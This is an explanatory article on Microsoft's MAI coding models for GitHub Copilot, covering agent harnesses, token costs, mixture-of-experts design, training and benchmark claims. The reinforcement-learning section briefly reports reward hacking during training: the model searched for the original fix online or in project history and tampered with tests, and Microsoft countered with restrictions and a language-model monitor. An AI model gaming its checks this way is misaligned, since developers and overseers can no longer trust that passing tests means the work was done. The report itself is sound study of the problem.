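# MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash, Microsoft's coding models of November 2026

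## Coding agents, GitHub Copilot and why Microsoft builds its own models

MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash are language models for programming that Microsoft trained itself. It released them on November 17, 2026 in GitHub Copilot, its AI service for software developers. GitHub (2026) presented MAI Code 2 as the model for complex work and Flash as the lighter, cheaper one for routine edits. MAI is short for Microsoft AI, a division led by Mustafa Suleyman, which also uses the name for its models.

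Microsoft argues that the two models match or come close to coding models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. Developers increasingly use such models as coding agents, in which a language model reads and edits files, runs commands and repeats these steps until a programming task is done. This makes the cost harder to determine than a price per unit suggests.

### One bug fix, step by step

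Suppose an online shop's checkout page applies a discount code twice whenever a customer reloads the page. A developer describes the fault to a coding agent and asks for a fix.

A program called the harness puts the developer's request into a longer text before sending it to the model. That text also includes standing instructions, sometimes hundreds of lines long, and a list of tools, which are functions the harness can carry out, such as searching files or running a command in the terminal. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *How coding agents work* that the model itself only continues a text. It does so in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words that software has converted into numbers.

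The model first outputs a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that specifies a search of the project for the word "discount". The harness extracts the call, runs the search, adds the list of matching files to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The model then makes a second tool call to open the file that handles the checkout page, and the harness adds the file's contents to the conversation too.

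The model then generates an edit that replaces a few lines of that file. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool, so the harness can check permissions first. When Copilot runs this loop inside a code editor, the agent asks the user to approve its code changes and terminal commands.

Most software projects contain tests, small programs that check whether the main program still behaves as it should. The harness now runs the shop's 40 tests, and one fails because a customer who swaps one discount code for another no longer gets a discount. The harness adds the failure message to the conversation, and the model generates a second edit to fix the problem. This time all 40 tests pass. The model then outputs a message that describes the change and contains no tool call, so the harness ends the loop and the developer decides whether to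 keep the result.

Sources differ on how much of this the model does. In the UT Austin slides, the model chooses each step, and the harness checks and executes it. Sebastian Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, assigns more to the harness, including deciding what to inspect next and when to stop. Either way, a test of a coding agent measures the model and the harness together.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time: the instructions, the request, the search results, the files and the output of both test runs. All of it has to fit in the context window, the number of tokens a model can process at once. A small repair like this one fits easily, but a long task in a large project may not.

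### What the work costs

Resending the conversation also raises the cost, since providers charge for the tokens a model takes in as well as those it generates. Suppose the first call to a model sends 10,000 tokens, and each later call sends 4,000 more than the one before. A model that fixes the bug in six calls takes in 120,000 tokens, which cost 24 cents at $2 per million. A second model is priced at $1 per million input tokens but needs twelve calls, so it takes in 384,000 tokens, which cost 38 cents.

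Real bills are lower than this because of caching. When a provider has recently processed the opening part of a conversation, it can reuse much of the calculation, and most providers charge less for those cached tokens. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price, the two invented bills fall to 7.8 and 8.7 cents, and the model with the lower price per token still costs more to use.

Most models in the price list in GitHub's *How model pricing works* cost five times as much per output token as per input token. Many current models also generate reasoning, which is text that works through the problem before the answer or the next tool call. Reasoning often helps with debugging, as Willison notes, but it uses more tokens. Very long conversations can also cost extra. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GitHub doubles the input price once the input exceeds 272,000 tokens.

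The cost of an agent's work depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses, so the price alone is a poor guide. The cost per task, meaning the average bill for one attempt at a job, is more useful.

### Mixture-of-experts and active parameters

The price per token still matters, and it depends partly on how much computing each token requires. A language model produces each token by combining its input with its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A conventional, or dense, model uses all of its parameters for every token.

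A sparse mixture-of-experts network does less work per token. Some of its layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, the experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and sends the token to only a few of them. The layer then adds up their results, giving more weight to those the router scored higher. If *h* is the numerical representation of the token, *E* an expert and *g* its weight, a layer that selects eight experts computes

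*g*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *g*₈*E*₈(*h*)

and leaves the remaining experts idle. The parameters that do take part in processing a given token are the active parameters.

According to Systems Analysis Wiki's *MAI (Microsoft)*, each mixture-of-experts layer in MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's general reasoning model, has 512 experts and uses eight per token. The model has about 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion, or under 4 percent, are active. Each active parameter accounts for roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the amount of arithmetic is closer to that of a dense model with 35 billion parameters than to that of one with nearly a trillion.

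Using eight experts out of 512 makes a model cheaper to run, but not 64 times cheaper, because other parts of the network process every token, and the router and the traffic between chips add work. The operator also has to store all the experts, since the next token may need any of them. The saving goes first to the operator, and how much of it reaches developers depends on pricing. A model that is cheap per token can still produce a large bill if it uses many tokens.

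### GitHub Copilot

GitHub is a Microsoft-owned service where developers store code and work on it together. Its AI product, GitHub Copilot, completes lines of code as a developer types, answers questions in a chat window and runs coding agents. Developers can use the chat on GitHub's website, in its mobile app and in code editors such as Visual Studio Code, Xcode and those from JetBrains. They can also assign a reported problem to an agent that works unattended and submits its changes for review, or use Copilot from the command line with Copilot CLI.

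Copilot supplies the harness, and the user picks the model. Users can switch models in the middle of a conversation by clicking the current model's name in the chat window and choosing another from the menu. On GitHub's website, they can also resend a request to a different model and compare the answers. In the editors, they can select Auto to let Copilot choose the model. Companies can restrict switching for their employees.

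Copilot's model menu has models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as well as Microsoft's own. In GitHub's price list, a million input tokens cost 10 cents with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and $10 with GPT-6 Astra. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the range of models on an earnings call in October 2026, describing the automatic routing of tasks among competing models as a way to keep customers from getting stuck with any one of them (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). A Microsoft model in Copilot therefore competes for each request with models from Microsoft's own suppliers.

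GitHub has billed Copilot by usage since June 1, 2026. It prices the input, output and cached tokens of each request at the chosen model's rate, then converts the total into AI credits worth one cent each. Every plan includes a monthly allowance of credits, and subscribers who use it up can pay for more. The $10 Pro plan's allowance was 1,500 credits in June 2026, according to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*.

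### From OpenAI's models to Microsoft's own

For most of Copilot's history, Microsoft relied on other companies' models. The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio* recounts that Microsoft has been OpenAI's partner since 2019 and that Copilot, which launched in 2021, ran mainly on OpenAI's models. ITPro's *There is no one model to rule every scenario* describes how GitHub added Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in late 2024, which gave Microsoft more suppliers but meant Copilot still relied on other companies' models.

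The contract with OpenAI was part of the reason. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that it barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most mental work. It also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. Those limits applied when Suleyman arrived in March 2024 to lead the new Microsoft AI division. He had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and then the startup Inflection AI, and much of Inflection's team also moved to Microsoft. The division was first responsible for Microsoft's consumer assistant, which is also called Copilot but is separate from GitHub Copilot.

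The MAI name appeared in May 2025 on MAI-DS-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that Microsoft had trained further. The first language model that Microsoft AI trained from beginning to end was MAI-1-preview, which it opened to public testing on August 28, 2025. Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* (2025) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model, trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for following instructions and answering everyday questions. MAI-1-preview was not a coding model, and Microsoft said it would keep using its partners' models alongside its own.

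Microsoft was already trying to train its models efficiently. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*, compared those 15,000 chips with the more than 100,000 that xAI had used to train Grok. Suleyman said Microsoft needed fewer because it selected its training data carefully and avoided using computing power on text that taught the model little. Albergotti expected the model itself to impress few people, but thought the move was probably crucial for Microsoft in the long run.

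Two months later, on October 28, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a revised contract with OpenAI that lets it pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The contract still limits computing power, but only for AGI work that uses OpenAI's intellectual property, and the limits are far above what the leading models of the time had required. Microsoft also kept a stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI and rights to its models and products through 2032. Nine days after the announcement, Suleyman set up a "superintelligence" team within the division to build more advanced models.

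Suleyman has mostly explained the effort in terms of independence. He told Albergotti that a company of Microsoft's size must have the expertise to build the strongest models itself. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that the aim was self-sufficiency, though Quartz noted in its account of the interview that the relationship with OpenAI would continue. Independence alone doesn't fully explain the effort, since Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 and was in no danger of running out of models to sell.

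Microsoft also builds its own models to gain control and reduce costs. A company that trains its own model can fit it to its products instead of accepting the size another developer chose. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel*, from mid-2026, argues that because Microsoft controls the model, the harness and the product's own tests, it can train efficient models for tasks that used to need larger and more expensive ones.

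Before GitHub introduced usage-based billing, a quick question and an agent session lasting several hours could cost the user the same amount. When it announced the change, GitHub (2026) said it had absorbed much of the rising cost of running the models and could not keep doing so. The new billing passed more of that cost on to customers, which made a cheaper model attractive to them as well as to Microsoft.

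In the spring of 2026, Copilot still had no coding model that Microsoft had built itself. GitHub's hosting page listed Microsoft's entries, Raptor mini and Goldeneye, as OpenAI models that Microsoft had fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular use. Copilot gained its first Microsoft-built coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, in June.

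## June to October 2026: the first generation of MAI coding models

Microsoft announced MAI-Code-1-Flash and six other models on June 2, 2026, at its Build developer conference. GitHub (2026) recommended it for lightweight coding work and offered it first in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), to people on individual plans. About 10 percent of those users had access at the start, according to Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), a transcript of the keynote. On June 18 the model also reached Copilot CLI, GitHub's website and editors such as Xcode, according to GitHub's *MAI-Code-1-Flash available on more Copilot surfaces* (2026).

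The model has 137 billion parameters in a sparse mixture-of-experts design and a context window of 256K tokens. It reads and writes only text. Microsoft trained it between March and May 2026, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026).

Some press coverage gave a much smaller size. Tech Times' *Microsoft's First In-House Coding Model Beats Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026) put it at 5 billion parameters. The number came from Microsoft, whose keynote speaker said the model had "just 5B parameters". Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, specified 5 billion active parameters. The model uses under 4 percent of its parameters for any one token, about the same share as MAI-Thinking-1.

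The model still needs enough memory to hold all 137 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, they take up about 274 gigabytes (GB). A model with 5 billion parameters would take up 10 GB and could run on many laptops.

### Built on MAI-Thinking-1

Three months is a short time to train a language model, but Microsoft started from a checkpoint, or saved intermediate state, of the larger MAI-Thinking-1. At that stage, MAI-Thinking-1 had been trained on a vast amount of text but not yet trained to perform tasks. Much of the coding model's ability therefore comes from the larger model's training data.

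The technical paper on the larger model, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes that data. The team trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, using 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Code made up 55 percent of the tokens, mathematics and science 21 percent and general web text 15 percent. The team had 7.4 trillion distinct tokens of code, so it used each one slightly more than twice on average. It used a further 3.55 trillion tokens, again mostly code, mathematics and science, to extend the context window in two steps from 16,384 tokens to 262,144, the 256K on the model card.

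The best mixture of training data is hard to predict from small trials. In an earlier experiment, the team trained two models with 23 billion active parameters each, one on a mixture that was about half code and the other on a mixture with extra science. On scientific text that neither model had seen, the science-heavy model did better at first, as the small trials had predicted, but the code-heavy model overtook it midway through training. The team suspects the cause was two sources, making up 11.8 percent of the science-heavy mixture, that had helped small models but were too repetitive to do much for a large one.

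MAI-Thinking-1 has about seven times as many parameters as the coding model, so Microsoft must have shrunk it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (August 2026) refers to a "compressed" checkpoint with 5 billion active parameters, but neither model card explains the compression. The technical paper lists smaller models of the same design, including ones with 100 billion and 159 billion parameters, so a 137-billion version would fit within that family.

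### The claim of no distillation

Microsoft promoted all seven models as trained without distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. Distillation is a fast way to acquire abilities, but according to the technical paper, those abilities are harder to steer and less robust when training continues for a long time.

In its first days online, Suleyman's post claimed "zero distillation" for the whole family. By June 8, Microsoft had replaced that sentence with the narrower claim that it does not distill from other labs.

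The narrower claim fits Microsoft's disclosures better, though not perfectly. According to Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 were among the models that helped prepare the training data. They labelled and sorted documents and wrote plain-language descriptions of public code. The labels only affect which documents a model trains on, but a model that trains on the descriptions is learning from text that OpenAI's models wrote. The June summary leaves open whether MAI-Code-1-Flash trained on them. Even if it did, descriptions of existing code would have taught it far less than OpenAI's solutions to programming tasks.

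Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026) is clearer about the August version. Microsoft did not train it directly on text from publicly available general-purpose models, and instead used text generated by checkpoints of MAI-Thinking-1. Training on that text is still distillation in the ordinary sense, but from Microsoft's own model.

Microsoft also used prompts and their context from Copilot users on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans who had not opted out. It gave these to the coding model as practice requests and used them to train a second model that scores answers. It did not train the coding model to imitate Copilot's answers to those users, many of which would have come from other companies' models. *MAI-Code-1-Flash* (Xu, 2026) states that Microsoft does not train on data from Copilot's Business and Enterprise customers.

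### Reinforcement learning in Copilot's harness

Microsoft trained the coding model from the checkpoint in three stages. First, a light round of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, taught it to follow instructions and formats reliably. It then trained on about 2 million synthetic agent tasks, starting with the simpler ones. The last and largest stage was reinforcement learning in more than 150,000 environments.

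An environment is a practice task that software can score. In the technical paper, each one consists of a sealed-off copy of a software project at some point in its history, a description of a problem, and tests that the model cannot see. The model works on the problem until it stops or runs out of turns. A grader then runs the hidden tests, and the result becomes the reward.

Microsoft built the environments for MAI-Thinking-1 from real repairs. It started with 102 million GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. It kept the 4.87 million that the project had accepted and that touched fewer than 15 files, changed both code and tests, and referred to a reported problem. An AI agent managed to set up a working copy of the project for 2.08 million of these.

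The team then ran each project's tests before and after the developer's original repair. At least one test had to fail before the repair and pass after it. For the shop in the earlier example, such a test would reload the checkout page and check that the discount applies only once. Tests that passed both times guard against repairs that break something else, such as the ability to swap one discount code for another. After more checks, 265,617 environments from 94,044 projects remained. Many had descriptions as vague as "fix things", so an AI agent rewrote the poor ones to give the model a fair chance of knowing what the tests required.

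During training, the model attempts each task many times, typically 128. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If a pass counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and 32 of the 128 attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Each successful attempt is then 0.75 above the average, and each failed one is 0.25 below it. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If the model always or never solves a task, all its attempts get the same score, which leaves no difference to learn from. Microsoft kept only tasks with a success rate between 10 and 80 percent.

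A model can also earn the reward without solving the problem. The team caught attempts in which the model looked for the original fix on the internet or in the project's stored history, and others in which it tampered with the tests. The team restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading. Some ways of tampering remained possible, so it also had a language model monitor the attempts.

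The coding model's card gives the number of its environments but not how many came from this collection. MAI-Thinking-1 was trained to code in a simple loop with two tools, one for running commands and one for replacing text in files, but MAI-Code-1-Flash was trained in the harness that Copilot's users have, with Copilot's tools and instructions. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) presents this as the model's main advantage over others in Copilot. This is plausible, since a model that has already called a tool thousands of times should make fewer mistakes with it.

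Microsoft also trained the model to answer simple requests briefly and reason more on hard ones. The announcement doesn't explain the method, but the technical paper describes one that could have this effect. For much of MAI-Thinking-1's training in mathematics and science, the team gave longer answers a smaller reward. If the reduction is modest, a short correct answer earns more than a long correct one, which still earns more than a short wrong one.

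### The tests against Claude Haiku 4.5

Microsoft compared the model with Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small, relatively cheap model, on four coding benchmarks. Three belong to the SWE-Bench family, in which a model tries to fix a reported problem in a real open-source project and hidden tests check the fix. SWE-Bench Verified is a selection of Python problems that human programmers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more varied problems, which often require changes to several files. SWE-Bench Multilingual covers other programming languages.

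In Terminal-Bench, the fourth benchmark, an agent types commands to complete tasks such as compiling a program or configuring a server. Tests then check the resulting state of the computer. Terminal-Bench covers more of the work around programming than SWE-Bench does, but less of the work of understanding a large project.

Both models ran in the Copilot harness with the same settings. The token counts are averages per task.

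| Benchmark | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tokens, MAI-Code-1-Flash | Tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Token saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.6% | 66.6% | 10,800 | 27,300 | 60% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 51.2% | 35.2% | 28,000 | 29,800 | 6% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 65.5% | 62.7% | 15,300 | 17,200 | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 54.8% | 41.6% | 21,600 | 25,000 | 14% |

MAI-Code-1-Flash had the higher pass rate on all four benchmarks, with a large lead of 16 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Microsoft also claimed "up to 60% fewer tokens" on harder problems, but the 60 percent figure comes from SWE-Bench Verified, the benchmark where MAI-Code-1-Flash had its highest pass rate. The saving on SWE-Bench Pro was 6 percent. The counts also appear to include only output tokens. Input tokens cost money too, so using 60 percent fewer output tokens would not make a task 60 percent cheaper.

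The set-up favoured Microsoft's model in two ways. Microsoft's model had trained in the harness, while the other model came from a company that builds for many harnesses. Microsoft had also trained its model on "SWE-Bench variants", the card's term for tasks in the same style as the benchmark. It removed material that overlapped with the test questions, but training on similar tasks can still raise a benchmark score more than it improves other work. The first advantage carries over to daily use in Copilot, but is much less relevant to developers who use another harness.

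Outside coding, the model beat Haiku 4.5 on tests of mathematics, science and following instructions. It scored 92.5 percent to Haiku's 83.3 on the 2026 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, and 75.0 to 46.1 on IF Bench, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions. The model card shows Haiku ahead by 36.6 percent to 36.4 in visual coding, which means writing code for something that appears on screen, although Microsoft claimed a win for its own model in the announcement.

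Microsoft wrote another test, with 186 questions in 34 categories, to separate reasoning from memory. Some questions reverse a famous puzzle, and others are impossible or lack the information needed for an answer. One example is based on the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another, and the contestant may switch. In the usual version, one door hides a car and switching is the better choice. In the reversed version, two doors hide cars and the host always reveals a car, so the contestant should stay, and a model that repeats the well-known answer gets it wrong.

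MAI-Code-1-Flash reached 85.8 percent "adjusted accuracy", which the announcement does not define, and did better overall than Haiku 4.5, whose score Microsoft did not give. It scored below 50 percent on some of the central categories, including Einstellung traps, where a familiar method keeps the solver from seeing the right one. The test is good for finding weaknesses but too small to rank models by category, because each category has only five or six questions on average and one answer can move its score by almost 20 points.

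Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, more than seven months before Microsoft chose it as the only model for comparison. The choice had some basis, because developers were still using Haiku 4.5 in Copilot that summer. But they could also choose OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 mini, which Microsoft left out of its comparisons until August. By November, Microsoft was comparing its small model with Claude Haiku 5.5 instead, in Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash*.

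### MAI Code 1.1 Flash, August 2026

Microsoft released the successor, MAI Code 1.1 Flash, ten weeks later, on August 11. It has 138 billion parameters, again with 5 billion active, and accepts images as well as text. A developer can, for example, give it a screenshot of a web page and ask for code that reproduces it. Microsoft added fewer than a million images to the training data, many of them screenshots and page layouts. The model soon replaced its predecessor, which CentrumXP (2026) reported would leave Copilot on September 10.

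According to Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026), developers had asked for better results on the command line and in .NET, Microsoft's framework for building applications. The announcement claims a 22 percent improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Copilot CLI and a 15 percent improvement on .NET tasks. The August model card lists the scores behind the 22 percent figure.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | Tokens per task | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tokens per task |
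|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 72.6% | 8,600 | 62.9% | 17,000 |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 71.6% | 10,800 | 51.7% | 14,200 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.2% | 9,400 | 60.7% | 21,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.8% | 20,900 | 49.4% | 25,500 |

The 22 percent is a relative increase, as the pass rate on Terminal-Bench rose by 11.2 points, from 51.7 to 62.9 percent. That is still a substantial gain for a model of the same size. The gain on SWE-Bench Verified was one point. The 15 percent figure for .NET is harder to assess because Microsoft published neither the scores nor the tasks.

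The harness is uncertain because the announcement refers to Copilot CLI, while the card describes a harness based on VS Code and lists Copilot CLI support as a future step. GitHub (2026) included Copilot CLI in the release on the first day, so Microsoft probably copied that part of the card from June without updating it.

In the August figures, Haiku 4.5 passed 69.8 percent of SWE-Bench Verified, up from 66.6 percent in June, and used 20,900 tokens per task, down from 27,300. MAI-Code-1-Flash's figures did not change, so its lead over Haiku shrank from 5 points to 1.8, and its token saving from 60 percent to 48 percent. Since neither model was new, something in the set-up must have changed, and its effect on the results was as large as many of the differences that companies advertise.

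On Terminal-Bench, MAI-Code-1-Flash's lead over Haiku fell from 13.2 points to 2.3, though the benchmark had also moved to a new version. GPT-5.4 mini would have been a harder comparison in June, because MAI-Code-1-Flash was 2.4 points ahead of it on SWE-Bench Verified but 9 points behind on Terminal-Bench.

MAI Code 1.1 Flash had mixed results with images. In Microsoft's internal test of building a web application from a screenshot, it had a pass rate of 42.1 percent, compared with 39.3 percent for GPT-5.4 mini and 10 percent for Haiku 4.5. On the hardest level of Vision2Web, which also tests turning images into websites, Haiku 4.5 came first with 13.7 percent, ahead of Microsoft's model with 11.5 percent.

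Microsoft also claims that the new model uses 25 percent fewer tokens per task in Copilot and produces them 25 percent faster. In benchmark tests, token use fell by 20 percent on SWE-Bench Verified but rose by 20 percent on Terminal-Bench, where quality improved most. Longer attempts may partly explain the better Terminal-Bench score.

The price fell by 73 percent, according to GitHub, to about a quarter of the first model's. Microsoft attributes the cut to more efficient training and operation. A smaller network can't explain it, because the two models have almost the same number of parameters. If the average task also needs 25 percent fewer tokens of every kind, its cost falls by about 80 percent. A task that needs 20 percent more tokens would still cost roughly two thirds less.

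### Code survival and return visits

Microsoft gave more weight to two measures from Copilot than to the benchmarks. It reported that code survival had risen by 4 percent and return visits by 9 percent. The August announcement defines neither, but Xu had introduced similar measures two weeks earlier. Xu's code survival was the share of a model's code that remained after ten minutes of active editing, and repeat usage was the share of people who came back within two or four days.

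Xu first compared developers who had picked a model themselves in VS Code's chat between June 2 and July 24. Code survival was 2 percent lower for Haiku 4.5 and 3 percent lower for GPT-5.4 mini than for MAI-Code-1-Flash. It was 3 percent higher for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 4 percent higher for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code, but those two generated 67 and 94 percent more tokens per turn, respectively. If the August figure uses the same definition, MAI Code 1.1 Flash roughly matched Kimi.

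People who choose different models may have different work to do. A developer who picks a small model for small edits will probably keep more of its code, whatever its quality. Xu therefore added an experiment in which Copilot's Auto setting assigned the models. Users who got Haiku 4.5 were 11 percent less likely to return within two days than those who got MAI-Code-1-Flash, and they used 11 percent more tokens. The figures for GPT-5.4 mini were 6 and 13 percent. This experiment is better evidence than the first comparison, and it gives a more realistic estimate of MAI-Code-1-Flash's token saving over Haiku, about 10 percent in daily use.

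Code survival has an advantage over any benchmark, because it covers developers' real tasks and the people who need the code judge it. But it only measures whether they keep the code, and they may keep code with a fault that nobody notices for a month. Return visits depend even more on things other than code quality, since a faster or cheaper model can bring people back without writing better code, and MAI Code 1.1 Flash was both faster and cheaper.

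The size of the gains is also uncertain, because Microsoft published only the changes, without the starting figures. If 80 percent of the code had survived before, a 4 percent rise could mean 83.2 percent, or 84 percent if Microsoft meant percentage points. Microsoft also did not specify whether Copilot assigned the two versions at random or whether the company compared August with earlier weeks. The gains would be fairly strong evidence that developers preferred the new version if the assignment was random, but weaker evidence if Microsoft compared different weeks, because Copilot and its users also changed over the summer.

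### A version for personal computers

On October 7 Microsoft released a smaller version of MAI Code 1.1 Flash for developers to download and run on their own machines. Microsoft compressed the model using quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Three bits can represent only eight values, so a typical method divides the parameters into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. If a block's scale is 0.1, the eight values might run from −0.4 to 0.3, and a parameter of 0.23 becomes 0.2. Each parameter loses some precision, but the network can still work nearly as well.

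At 16 bits per parameter, 138 billion parameters take up 276 GB, and at 3 bits about 52 GB. *깃허브 코파일럿, 윈도우서 로컬 모델 쓴다…기기용이 터미널 평가서 클라우드판 앞질렀다* (송, 2026) reported a size close to the 3-bit figure: 53 GB, a reduction of 80 percent. Microsoft recommends more than 120 GB of memory for the best performance. Besides the model, memory has to hold the operating system, the developer's other programs, and intermediate results for the conversation, which can take up a lot of space with a context window of 256K tokens.

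Few personal computers have that much memory. Copilot's local option first targeted Windows machines with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip, such as Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra. The mixture-of-experts design suits these machines fairly well. All 53 GB have to be in memory, but each token needs only the 5 billion active parameters, or about 2 GB at 3 bits each. *Advancing the Quality-Efficiency Frontier for Coding AI on Windows PCs* (Vijayan, 2026) combines quantization with speculative decoding, a technique that drafts several tokens with little compute, which the main model then checks all at once.

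Microsoft claims that the compressed model performs comparably to the original on SWE-Bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. According to 송, it beat the cloud version on a terminal test. Rounding a model's parameters doesn't normally improve it, so chance variation between runs is a likely explanation, unless Microsoft trained the model further while compressing it.

Jaloza (2026) announced in *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot* that Copilot would decide whether the local model could handle each task or a larger model in the cloud was needed. Microsoft promised experimental access in the GitHub Copilot app, Copilot CLI and VS Code by the end of October. Calls to the local model carry no usage charge, which could make it attractive for the many small steps of an agent's work. However, 송 pointed out that choosing the local model does not take Copilot offline.

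## November 17, 2026: what the two new models do and what changed

MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash were two of seven models that Microsoft released on November 17, 2026, at its Ignite conference in San Francisco. The others included MAI Cyber 2 Flash, for computer security, and the image generator MAI Image 2.7. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) gives cost as the main reason for the release. Customers are spending more on tokens and want prices low enough to keep agents running around the clock.

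The release also added a tier above the small models that made up the first generation. GitHub described the new pair as a move from lightweight assistance to complex software engineering. 송 (2026), in *코파일럿 MAI Code 2, 비용 40%에 GPT-6.1 Sol 성능 98%…할인가 기준*, reported that Copilot puts MAI Code 2 in its "powerful" class, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Flash in its "lightweight" class. MAI Code 2 Flash is therefore the direct successor to MAI Code 1.1 Flash. MAI Code 2 has no predecessor among Microsoft's coding models, so any difference between it and 1.1 Flash reflects both three months of progress and a change of class.

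### What each model is for

Microsoft recommends MAI Code 2 for deep debugging, user interfaces, changes that span several files, and reasoning about a whole repository (all the files of a project), according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026). GitHub also recommends it for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Among user interfaces, Microsoft tuned the model for dashboards and charts, according to TrustList's software directory entry *MAI Code 2* (2026).

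Suppose the online shop from the earlier example wants to sell gift cards that can pay for part of an order. The checkout page needs a new field. The database has to record two payments for one order, the refund code has to decide how much goes back to each, and the confirmation email has to list both. The model has to find every place that needs to change, including ones the developer forgot to mention, such as a monthly sales report that assumes one payment per order. If it misses the report, all the tests may still pass while the shop counts some revenue twice.

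MAI Code 2 Flash is for frequent, smaller jobs: explaining code, making targeted edits and fixing routine faults. A developer at the same shop might ask it to explain an unfamiliar function or to clarify the message shown when a discount code has expired. Such a task involves one or two files, and the developer can check the result in a minute.

Developers often find it hard to tell in advance which model a task needs. For example, a discount that applies twice may come from one faulty line, or from two servers handling the same order at the same moment. Because Copilot lets users switch models mid-conversation, a developer can start with Flash and move to MAI Code 2 if the first repair fails. However, the second model then has to process the whole conversation from the beginning, because it cannot reuse the calculations cached for the first.

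Microsoft also claims that MAI Code 2 produces changes that a project's maintainers would accept, which is a higher standard than passing tests. A maintainer may reject a working fix because it duplicates existing code, touches files it didn't need to touch or ignores the project's conventions.

### The limits Microsoft names

Microsoft says it has not yet tuned either model for harder problems, such as fundamental science research and very long agent tasks. The second limit matters more to Copilot users, who can give long jobs to the Copilot cloud agent. GitHub offers both models in that agent, which works unattended and submits its changes for review.

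Long tasks are difficult partly because mistakes accumulate. An agent that got each step right 99 percent of the time and never noticed an error would complete a 50-step task without a mistake about 61 percent of the time, and a 500-step task less than 1 percent of the time. Real agents catch many of their errors by running tests. Long tasks are also difficult because once a conversation outgrows the context window, the harness has to shorten or drop earlier parts of it, and the model can lose track of a decision it made hours before.

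A model improves most at the kind of task it is trained on. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft built training tasks from repairs that touched fewer than 15 files. Microsoft has not disclosed whether it trained the Code 2 models on similar tasks. If it did, they would have had little training on work that lasts for days.

The limit is compatible with Microsoft's talk of agents that run around the clock, as long as those agents work through a queue of separate, fairly short tasks. But Microsoft has not said how long a task can be. A company that wants to hand over a large job, such as moving an old application to a new framework, would have to find the limit by trial or divide the work into smaller pieces.

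### Access in GitHub Copilot

Both models became available in Copilot on the day of the announcement. MAI Code 2 comes with the Pro, Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans. Flash, the smaller model, also comes with the Free and Student plans. Eligible subscribers on annual plans can use both.

Users can select the models in Visual Studio Code, Visual Studio, JetBrains editors, Xcode, Eclipse, Copilot CLI, the cloud agent, the Copilot app, and GitHub's website and mobile apps. The June rollout of MAI-Code-1-Flash was much slower, taking 24 days to reach business customers.

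Administrators had to switch on the June model before their developers could use it, according to GitHub's *MAI-Code-1-Flash for Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise* (2026). Under the policy GitHub described in November, new models switch on automatically unless an administrator has turned off the general default or blocked the particular model. An organisation that wants to review a model before its developers send it company code now has to change one of those settings in advance.

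MAI Code 1.1 Flash leaves Copilot on December 18. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* (2026) lists it among ten models that GitHub is withdrawing between mid-November and that date. In organisations that turned the default off, an administrator has to enable the replacements.

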